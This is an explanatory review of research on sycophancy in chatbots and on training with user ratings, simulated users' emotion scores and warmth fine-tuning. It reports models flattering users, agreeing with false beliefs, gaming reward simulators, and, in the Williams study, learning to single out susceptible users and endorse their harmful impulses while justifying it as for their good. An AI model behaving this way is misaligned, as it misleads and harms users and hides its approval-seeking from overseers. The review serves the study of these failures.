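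Measured sycophancy seems to have fallen in newer models. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models when the company removed it from ChatGPT. Anthropic has said that its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. But these scores depend heavily on how sycophancy is defined. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and points out that this research doesn't examine whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

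### What annotators reward

If approval rewards flattery, the bias should also appear in ordinary preference comparisons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. The team then fitted a model of the annotators' choices:

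P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function, φ is +1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the strength of that feature's effect. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap split into named parts, so the fitted strengths show what the annotators tended to favour. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

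Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Truthful replies also won more often. No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so with all else equal, agreeing with the user raised it from 50% to about 56% at most.

Training can magnify even a bias this small. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. With β = 0.1, training on that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(2.4), or about 11.

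Sharma and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply agreeing with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher in 45% of cases. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

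The crowd workers in that experiment had not written the users' messages, so the replies were not flattering them. When they chose the wrong reply, it had probably persuaded them. Someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs up is often judging what it wrote about their own plan or quarrel. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that rewards will favour agreement more when they are learned from people rating replies to their own prompts than from independent annotators, because people who write a false belief into a prompt usually share it. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a riskier source of reward than comparisons by paid annotators, even though the ratings come from the people the model is meant to serve.

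### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues also work out when training on a biased reward makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing replies, m₀ the average over the correcting ones and Z the average over all of them. Training to the optimum changes the share of agreeing replies by

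p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Sycophancy therefore rises if m₁ is greater than m₀ and falls if m₁ is smaller. The business-plan example has the same form, with flattery in place of agreement. For a thumbs weight of 0.6, the formula gives a rise of 25 percentage points, from 20% to 45%, as in the table. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a given falsehood. Because m₁ averages exponentials, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can raise it above m₀ even when correcting replies have the higher average reward.

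To measure how often agreement earns a higher reward than correction, the team took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew in best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

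This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced how often replies accepted a wrong answer the user suggested or repeated the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to praise a text because the user liked it. Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which prompts the training uses and which replies the starting model tends to write.

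Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy from the same formula. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies, just large enough to bring them back to their original share. In the business-plan example with a thumbs weight of 0.6, the penalty is 0.12, which equals the flattering reply's lead. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the one produced with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. But the penalty requires a program to recognise agreement with a false belief, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the program misses. The team did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

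Both pretraining and preference training contribute to the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training on multiple-choice questions. When a question included somebody's claim about the answer, even models without fine-tuning shifted towards the claimed answer. They shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Pretraining alone had therefore taught them to treat a claim as evidence.

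The results were different when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer. Models without fine-tuning mostly kept their answers, while every fine-tuned version gave them up more often. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning and less often after DPO. In the OLMo 2 family, they gave in more often after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains models to copy example replies and uses no approval ratings, so some of this behaviour must come from the examples, perhaps because they contain many polite apologies.

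Most of these models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the tests read a single letter as the answer, so they don't show how a model that reasons first would behave. But the results reveal a problem with simple sycophancy scores. A suggestion changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer. A suggestion that takes 2 points off the original answer's lead can overturn a lead of 1.5 but not one of 4. Fine-tuning made these leads about two to twenty times as large. A newer model may therefore change its answers less often because it is more certain, including when it is wrong, and still give the user's opinion just as much weight.

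### People prefer advice that takes their side

The April update flattered people about their decisions and feelings, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this kind of sycophancy, first by measuring how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. One set of prompts contained requests for general personal advice. Another came from 2,000 Reddit posts about conflicts where other users had voted that the writer was in the wrong. A third described harmful acts, such as deceiving somebody.

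Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, published in *Science* in 2026, reports that the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did on the first two sets. This figure probably means percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero by design, which rules out a relative increase, and the preprint's figures for the two sets, 47 and 51, average 49. On the general questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, which puts the models at about 86%.

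The models also endorsed the harmful acts in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements drew such a reply, so the models endorsed the acts in roughly one in ten of all the statements.

The team then ran randomised experiments to see how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict in which other people had judged the main character to be in the wrong. They then read a chatbot's reply that either endorsed or criticised the character's behaviour, and answered from the character's point of view. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the team had made either affirming or not. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

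The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming chatbot compared with the other one, on seven-point scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

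Participants also trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The published version has more than 2,400 participants, and Stanford describes the same pattern. People rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so they apparently didn't notice which one was taking their side. The affirming replies rarely told users outright that they were right. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called this unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

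The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so some of the effect may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. An exploratory analysis supports part of this explanation, since the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective less often. Still, in both experiments, as in OpenAI's A/B test, people gave higher ratings to replies that served them worse.

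The preference for flattery was moderate. If the quality ratings in the second experiment roughly follow a bell curve, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Someone who talked to the affirming chatbot would then give a higher rating than someone who talked to the other chatbot about 59% of the time. This is close to the 56% in Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, and a reward model could learn this preference just as easily.

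### Models that learn whom to flatter

People may prefer flattery on average, but they differ. Some want encouragement, while others dislike it and give a thumbs down, so a model earns the most reward if it can tell them apart. In a study by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rewarded a chatbot for supporting harmful impulses. The chatbot learned to pick out susceptible users and support their impulses, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

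The researchers started with models that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. Better-rated replies could arise only through random variation, but the method still overcame the safety training. A chatbot trained on political questions learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

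The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent, which might have made the chatbot's task too easy. But the result held without that description, as long as the chatbot could detect some difference between the two groups. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore not reveal that it is pursuing approval.

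Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes worsened sycophancy, which is consistent with this argument, but it did not report that GPT-4o treated susceptible people differently.

The team did not repeat the experiment with real users, partly because of the cost and the risk of harming them. Ordinary tests for sycophancy often missed the chatbot's behaviour because they didn't include the cues that triggered it, so developers have to test a model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on.

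### What ratings get right

Ratings still have value. OpenAI considers the thumbs signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. On 60% to 70% of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the reward models favoured correcting the user on average, and selecting for higher reward on those prompts made sycophancy less common. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, annotators rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. A developer who discarded all such data would lose the signal that trains a model to correct people.

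In a randomised 2024 study by María Victoria Carro, participants trusted an assistant less when it was sycophantic, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. The kind of question may explain the difference. People can often tell when a flattering answer to a factual question is wrong, but they have no such check when they describe a quarrel. If so, approval is a better reward for answers that users can check than for personal advice. OpenAI later used clinicians' judgements for the hardest personal conversations.

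One way to reduce the problem is to have independent annotators compare replies to users' prompts without seeing the rater's opinion. The annotators aren't the ones being flattered, but they can still prefer a persuasive falsehood, as the crowd workers did. Another way is to change the model's instructions. Cheng's team found that having a model start its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

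### Would later feedback help?

OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction assumes that people come to regret flattery. In the business-plan example, with a thumbs weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.12 higher. Suppose the developer also asks for a rating months later, when the business plan has failed, and users give the candid reply an average of 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. A weight of 0.3 on this later rating cancels the flattering reply's lead. But if only one user in 20 has found out by then that the plan was bad, and the rest rate both replies the same, the average difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.02. The later rating would then need a weight of 6 to cancel the lead, and at that weight its noise would outweigh the other rewards.

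Later feedback works best where the outcome is visible, as it is with Cursor's code edits, and is harder to use for personal advice. After talking to the affirming chatbot, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A person who never apologises doesn't learn what an apology would have achieved, and may still think well of the chatbot months later.

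Delaying ratings until users have seen some consequences can even reward worse advice. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and they rated the chatbot for the rest of the conversation after deciding. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks and push users to go ahead. The researchers admit that this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether taking later ratings into account reduces manipulation or worsens it. They expect that better training methods for long conversations would make manipulation more effective.

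The customers who demanded GPT-4o's return in August 2025 had used it for months, so their attachment was more than a brief reaction to a compliment. They had been using the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the April update, and some wanted it for creative work. Even so, a measure of long-term satisfaction would have counted their loyalty in GPT-4o's favour, although it scored worst for sycophancy among OpenAI's models.

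## Rewards from simulated users that report their emotions

Users' immediate ratings reward flattery, and useful later ratings can take months to arrive. Some researchers therefore have a language model play the user. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a chatbot on conversations with simulated users. After each reply, the simulator outputs a number for how the simulated user feels, and the final number is the reward. They presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026.

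The MIT experiments of 2019 used real users' sentiment as a reward and could learn only from stored conversations. Simulation removes this limit because a simulated user can respond to any reply, and a cruel reply hurts nobody. The drawback is that no real person ever reports a feeling.

### How the simulated user works

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, first built the simulator to test chatbots, in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, plays the user. Before each conversation, a language model prepares the character in three steps.

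1. It writes a persona with a job, hobbies and a way of speaking, based on an age, three character traits and three sentences that the person might say to friends.
2. It writes the story of a problem, such as a conflict at work, including what the character has already tried.
3. It gives the character one of eight hidden goals, such as getting useful advice or being listened to, and spells out which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.

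DeepSeek-V3 then runs twice for every reply from the chatbot. In the first run, it writes what the reply was meant to express, whether this fits the hidden goal, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It then gives a change in mood between −10 and +10, which the program adds to a score from 0 to 100. In the second run, it writes the character's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The character may hint at the hidden goal but not reveal it. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low.

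The reward for the whole conversation is

r = e_T / 100

where e_T is the score after the last reply. The main text allows ten turns per conversation, while the appendix gives eight. A character who starts at 40 needs six perfect replies to reach 100, so with eight turns the chatbot can afford only one reply that costs the full 10 points.

### One message, four replies

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same simulated user sends the same opening message to four chatbots. The user has been going to a lot of events but feels that something is missing, and asks whether the chatbot has ever felt that way. The score starts at 40.

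| Chatbot | Reply | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Describes the feeling, suggests a wish for deeper connection and asks what is missing | 50 |
| o3 | Names four "gaps" and lists exercises for filling them | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Advises looking out for the moments that excite the user | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compares the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base and lists possible causes | 30 |

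If the conversations had ended there, the rewards would have been 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. The user tells Gemini that the analogy is impressive, but that the real trouble is coming home to an empty house. After o3's list, the user describes a blind date who hardly reacted to their achievements and says how much the rejection hurt. GPT-4o's reply scored highest, although the user mostly repeats the opening message in response. So the score doesn't measure how much a reply gets someone to open up.

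Suppose the conversation with GPT-4o continued and the score went from 50 to 58, 49, 57 and 64. The reward would be 0.64 for the whole conversation, including the reply that lowered the score by 9 points. The model therefore has to learn from many conversations which replies help. *RLVER* also describes a reward after each turn in one passage, but mentions only the final score when describing the experiments.

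### What training changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 500 scenarios. They used either PPO or GRPO, and had the model either answer directly or write out its reasoning before each reply. A reply earned no reward if its reasoning was not in the required format.

They then tested the models on the Sentient benchmark, which has 100 other scenarios and uses the same simulator. A model's result is its average final score. In the table, a success is a conversation that reached 100 and a failure is one that ended below 10. "Small talk" is a separate set of everyday conversations with simulated users. The last two columns give the percentages of mathematics and programming problems the model solved.

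| Training | Sentient score | Successes | Failures | Small talk | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 |

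The best version nearly matched GPT-4o (79.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.4) on the kind of conversation it was trained for. In small talk, however, it scored 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3.

The training reduced general ability little. The MATH500 score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, which is six fewer correct answers out of 500 and well within chance, and the programming score rose slightly. But these tests contain no upset users who are wrong about something, and models fine-tuned to sound warm can become less accurate in such conversations.

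Of the four versions, PPO with written reasoning scored best and PPO without it scored worst, after its performance collapsed during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is more stable and PPO can reach a higher peak, but the evidence for the higher peak is weak. With written reasoning, PPO leads GRPO by 7.2 points. If final scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the difference between two averages over 100 conversations has a standard error of about 4. The paper also gives GRPO's score as 77.7 in one place. On 30 test conversations tracked throughout training, GRPO reached 83.8 and PPO 79.7.

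The benefit of written reasoning is clearer under PPO, at 17.5 points. In two sample conversations, the simulated user's boss has dismissed an idea the user put forward at work, and the user's hidden goal is to receive sincere praise and support. The model without reasoning offers to help improve the proposal, and does so again after the user says it would feel even better to hear someone say they believe in them. The model with reasoning writes that the user needs affirmation, then praises their courage and honesty. When a language model graded both models on several skills from 1 to 5, the one with reasoning scored 3.56 for depth of empathy, and the one without scored 3.77 for practical solutions.

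### Easier and harder users

The standard simulated user is fairly easy to please. According to Wang and colleagues, it may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply doesn't address its goal. They built a harder version that reveals less about itself and cheers up only when the chatbot meets the user's goal. The same replies improved the standard user's mood 52.4% of the time and the harder user's 33.1%. They repeated the PPO training with the harder users and tested every model on both kinds of user.

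| Users in training | Replies | Score with standard users | Score with harder users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | Written reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | Direct | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Harder | Written reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Training with harder users gave worse results even when the test used harder users, probably because a weak model rarely pleases them and so gets few examples of success to learn from. A natural next step, which the paper doesn't test, would be to start with easy users and make them harder as the model improves.

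The table also shows that the best model lost almost 20 points when the simulated users became more reserved. Real people who need support may be even more reserved. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) warns that simulated help-seekers often explain themselves clearly, respond constructively and accept support within a few turns, which makes chatbots look better than they are.

### What "verifiable" means here

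RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The name follows a method used in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against the correct one or run the code. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable and deterministic because each change follows from fixed reasoning steps based on the persona, the conversation and the goal. They expected this to avoid some of the reward hacking that affects ordinary reward models, which give scores without reasons.

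The list of questions and the arithmetic, which adds up the changes and divides by 100, are fixed, but each change is a language model's judgement, given as a number between −10 and +10. Even if DeepSeek-V3 always gave the same number for the same conversation, the reward could still fail to match how a person would feel. The written reasons let a developer look for mistakes, which is an advantage over a bare score.

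In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, chatbots' scores depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The same ten chatbots averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. The simulators ranked the chatbots in similar orders, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, so the choice matters less for comparing finished chatbots than for training, where a policy can learn whatever raises one simulator's score. In spot checks, GPT-4o gave credit for lines such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked down generic comfort. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the user could earn rewards for empty reassurance.

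The team also had four annotators read 100 conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and say whether the user's mood should rise or fall. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average and with each other 78.5% of the time. If rises and falls were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.71 and 0.57. That is good agreement for emotion labelling, and much better than annotators reached on GoEmotions.

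The test was limited, though. The annotators judged only the direction of the change, while the reward also depends on its size. They were predicting the mood of a fictional character whose likely reactions were already written down, so they were partly checking whether the simulator had followed its instructions. Agreement between outsiders also doesn't establish how someone feels, as Li and colleagues' study of social media users showed. And the test came before RLVER's training, so it doesn't show whether the simulator's judgements still match people's when the replies come from a policy trained to raise its scores.

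A further check compared the emotion scores with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships, especially in counselling. DeepSeek-V3 gave these ratings instead of a client, based on the inner thoughts it had written for the simulated user. The correlation was 0.82, which shows that the simulator is consistent with itself.

### Training and testing with the same simulator

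Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper reports no human evaluation of the trained chatbot. The main evidence that it became more empathetic comes from the Sentient benchmark, where DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user, just as it did in training. The test scenarios are new but use the same eight hidden goals. Ziegler and colleagues warned against using the same workforce for training and evaluation, and here a single language model fills both roles. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates some kind of reply, training will make such replies more common, which will raise the benchmark score.

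On the Sentient leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3 scored only 37.6 as a chatbot, with another copy of itself playing the user, while the much smaller Qwen model reached 79.2 after training. Recognising a comforting reply may be easier than writing one, in which case a model can train a policy that writes better replies than it does. Or the small model may have learned what this particular simulator scores highly. People's ratings of both models' replies would help to decide between these explanations.

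Wang and colleagues checked for one kind of reward hacking, writing longer replies to get a higher score. The PPO version with reasoning was at first more concise than the version without it, and its output grew longer only after its scores had risen. This is fair evidence that padding didn't cause the improvement. They also classified the support strategies in the replies, and found that praise and deep empathy became much more common during training while advice stayed rare. They take this as a sign of genuine empathy, but a model learning to flatter would also praise users more.

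### Users who want to hear that they are right

The hidden goals could lead the chatbot to flatter users. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, they want sincere praise for what they did. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the surest way to a high reward is to approve of the user. The scenarios with the first goal closely resemble the personal conflicts in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but RLVER's reward doesn't account for whether the user was at fault or becomes less willing to make amends.

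A policy that flattered everyone would do badly with users who have other goals. In 66 scenarios the user wants help to reflect on their own part in what happened, and in another 66 they want a critical analysis of the problem. The best strategy is then to work out who wants approval and who wants criticism, and to respond accordingly, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to do. Wang and colleagues hoped that varied users would reduce reward hacking. Variety does prevent a policy from succeeding with one stock reply, but the policy can still learn which users to flatter.

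In the sample conversation about the rejected idea, the trained model tells the user that speaking up was leadership, although the user hasn't said what the idea was. This reply may be kind, and it is what the simulated user wanted, but a person might later regret believing it.

GPT-4o's scores on the Sentient benchmark give another reason for caution. The August 2024 version scored 31.8, and the March 2025 version scored 79.9, the highest of the 18 models on the first leaderboard. The March version came out a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew, but GPT-4o was prone to sycophancy even without that update. The higher score may reflect sycophancy, a better understanding of people, or both, so a developer who trains on this reward needs a separate test for sycophancy.

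### Rewarding improvement over other replies

The final score depends partly on the user. A cheerful user might reach 80 after mediocre replies, while a despairing one might stay at 40 whatever the chatbot writes. GRPO deals with this by comparing four conversations from the same starting point. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison for each reply in LUSTER, a system that helps users complete tasks that involve searching a database.

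At each turn, the policy writes several replies to the same message. A simulated user answers each reply and outputs an emotion, which is scored as m = +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, called the emotion advantage, is GRPO's advantage calculated from m.

Suppose a user is annoyed, and three of four possible replies leave them annoyed while the fourth calms them down. The values are −1, −1, −1 and 0, so the calming reply gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. The calming reply is rewarded even though it doesn't make the user happy. The system then picks one of the four replies at random and continues the conversation from there.

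This removes the credit for an earlier good mood that Nie and colleagues found at Meta, but not errors in the simulator. With only three values, the simulator also can't record whether a reply pleased the user a little or a lot.

Feng and colleagues add a reward for completing the user's task, calculated over the whole conversation, so a pleasant reply that books nothing receives a lower reward than it would from emotion alone. They report that training with the emotion signal improved both task success and users' sentiment overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the replies conveyed information. In conversations with human evaluators, the main differences appeared when the system had to recover from a misunderstanding, ask for clarification or end the conversation in a friendly way. The friendly endings resemble the farewells that Meta's heart reactions encouraged, although a polite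 ending usually comes at the right time in a booking conversation.

### Rewarding the user's reaction in hindsight

A single number also doesn't show what was wrong with a reply. A reply that gives advice too early and one that dismisses the user's feelings could both score 4 out of 10. *Listening to the Echo* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RAPO, a training method that uses written criticism as well as scores.

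The method starts with human conversations about emotional problems, from which GPT-4o picks out the turns that changed the course of a conversation. This removes many stock phrases that a model would otherwise practise repeatedly. For each remaining turn, the policy writes a group of replies and a simulated user reacts to each. Another language model reads all the replies and reactions together, then ranks, scores and critiques the replies. GRPO then trains the policy on the scores.

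The criticism enters training in a second way. In Ye and colleagues' illustration, a user says that their presentation failed and they feel overwhelmed. The chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear this and that it must be hard. The user thanks it but says they wanted to be told they had done well. RAPO takes the worst reply in each group and calculates how likely the policy would have been to write each token if it had already seen the user's reaction and the criticism. The training signal for a token is roughly

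log( probability with the feedback / probability without it )

If the word "sorry" had a probability of 0.30 without the feedback and 0.06 with it, the signal is log(0.2), or about −1.6. Training then makes the word less likely in that position. The policy learns which parts of the reply to change, not only that the reply was bad.

Ye and colleagues designed RAPO to prevent what they call hallucinated empathy, where a stock expression of sympathy earns full marks on an expert's checklist but leaves the user feeling unheard. Their results suggest the problem is real. On EmoHarbor, a test in which GPT-4o plays the user and rates the support from 1 to 5, GRPO training with a checklist reward lowered the overall scores of all three base models, in one case from 2.99 to 2.59.

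RAPO did better than GRPO, but its gains over the untrained models were small. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 2.27, 12.4% more than GRPO's 2.02 but 0.17 points above the untrained model's 2.10. The other two models gained 0.08 and 0.05 points. On the part of the test that measures improvement in the user's mood, Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.21 to 1.26. GPT-5 scored 3.83 overall without any of this training.

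These gains look very modest beside RLVER's rise from 13.3 to 79.2, though the comparison is loose because the two projects used different scales, methods and training data. But the simulated user in RAPO's training was a different model from the one in EmoHarbor, which makes it harder to score well by learning one simulator's preferences. Testing RLVER's model the same way would be informative.

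Ye and colleagues also asked people to compare replies from 50 simulated conversations. The raters preferred RAPO to a strong earlier method in 42% of cases and the earlier method in 24%, with the rest tied. If each conversation counts once, RAPO won 21 to 12, a margin that could easily be chance. It won 23 to 16 against a version that used a checklist instead of user reactions. RAPO's replies did not grow much longer during training, so padding probably doesn't explain its higher rewards. The team did not test how much the results depend on the choice of simulated user because training was too expensive.

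### Other ways to reward empathy

Reinforcement learning for empathy predates these simulators. EmpRL (2024) rewarded a model for relevance and for matching the level of empathy in a reference reply. This limits how much a policy can gain by exaggerating, because a reply can be too sympathetic as well as not sympathetic enough. But the reference is one person's answer to one message. Unlike a simulator, it can't show how the user would have reacted to a different reply that was just as good.

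Echo-N1 trains reward models on human judgements of empathy. This makes the score depend on what people think of a reply, but it also reintroduces annotator bias, since the people judging a reply are usually not the ones who needed support. RLVER's simulator avoids paying annotators for each judgement, but it still has some human bias because DeepSeek-V3 learned how upset people react from text that people wrote.

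EmoLLM trains a model to reason, before replying, about why the user feels as they do. Two people who have lost their jobs may need different replies if one is ashamed and the other is relieved, and a reward for sounding warm would not distinguish the two cases. The model's explanation is hard to check, though. A comforting reply is weak evidence that the model understood what was wrong, just as a reward model can choose the right reply for faulty reasons. A real user could confirm or correct the explanation, but a simulated user can only compare it with a story that another language model made up.

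## Models fine-tuned to sound warm

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, but the company had also trained it on users' ratings, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of a warm tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five chatbots to sound warm without using a reward. The warm versions gave more wrong answers than the originals, especially when users were sad or had stated a false belief.

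The team instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. No one chooses between a true reply and a pleasing one or scores the model's own replies during training, so the model can't learn to flatter by exploiting a reward. If its accuracy falls, the cause must be the examples, the training process or something the model had already learned.

This doesn't completely separate warmth from approval, because the developers had already trained all five models as assistants. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy often increases after training on preferences, so the models may already have linked warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that models may learn the link from human writing, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship.

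### How the models learned to sound warm

The team started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. They filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest into six types, such as factual questions, creative requests and refusals, and sampled equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They included refusals so that the training would not teach the models to stop refusing.

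GPT-4o then rewrote every reply, using instructions printed in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. It had to keep all facts unchanged and add little, but also offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend.

The five models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The warmth of their replies rose during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team tested the versions from the end of the second pass.

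The team measured warmth with SocioT Warmth, which uses GPT-2's probabilities. It compares how likely a reply is after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". In simplified form:

warmth = log P(reply | friend) − log P(reply | stranger)

A reply that GPT-2 finds 10% more likely after the friendly opening scores about 0.095. Human raters also judged the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

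The human ratings matter because the metric is weak. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that the metric gave the higher score to the reply people considered more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the paper's handwritten examples, "OK." scored higher than a long, sympathetic reply. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the original models, so a metric that favours short text could have exaggerated the change.

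### Errors, sadness and false beliefs

The team chose four tests with checkable answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and part of the MASK benchmark tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The team used 500 questions from each of the first three and all 125 from the part of MASK, and reworded the medical cases as questions about a user's relative. GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers, and the team compared a sample of its grades with human grades.

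The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on MASK and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for the model and test.

In other versions of the questions, the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the chatbot or mentioned how much was at stake. The user could also suggest a wrong answer. The table shows how much the warm models' error rates exceeded the originals' in each case.

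| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| False belief | 11.0 |
| False belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion. The team wrote only a few sentences for each emotion, and other ways of expressing sadness might have a larger or smaller effect.

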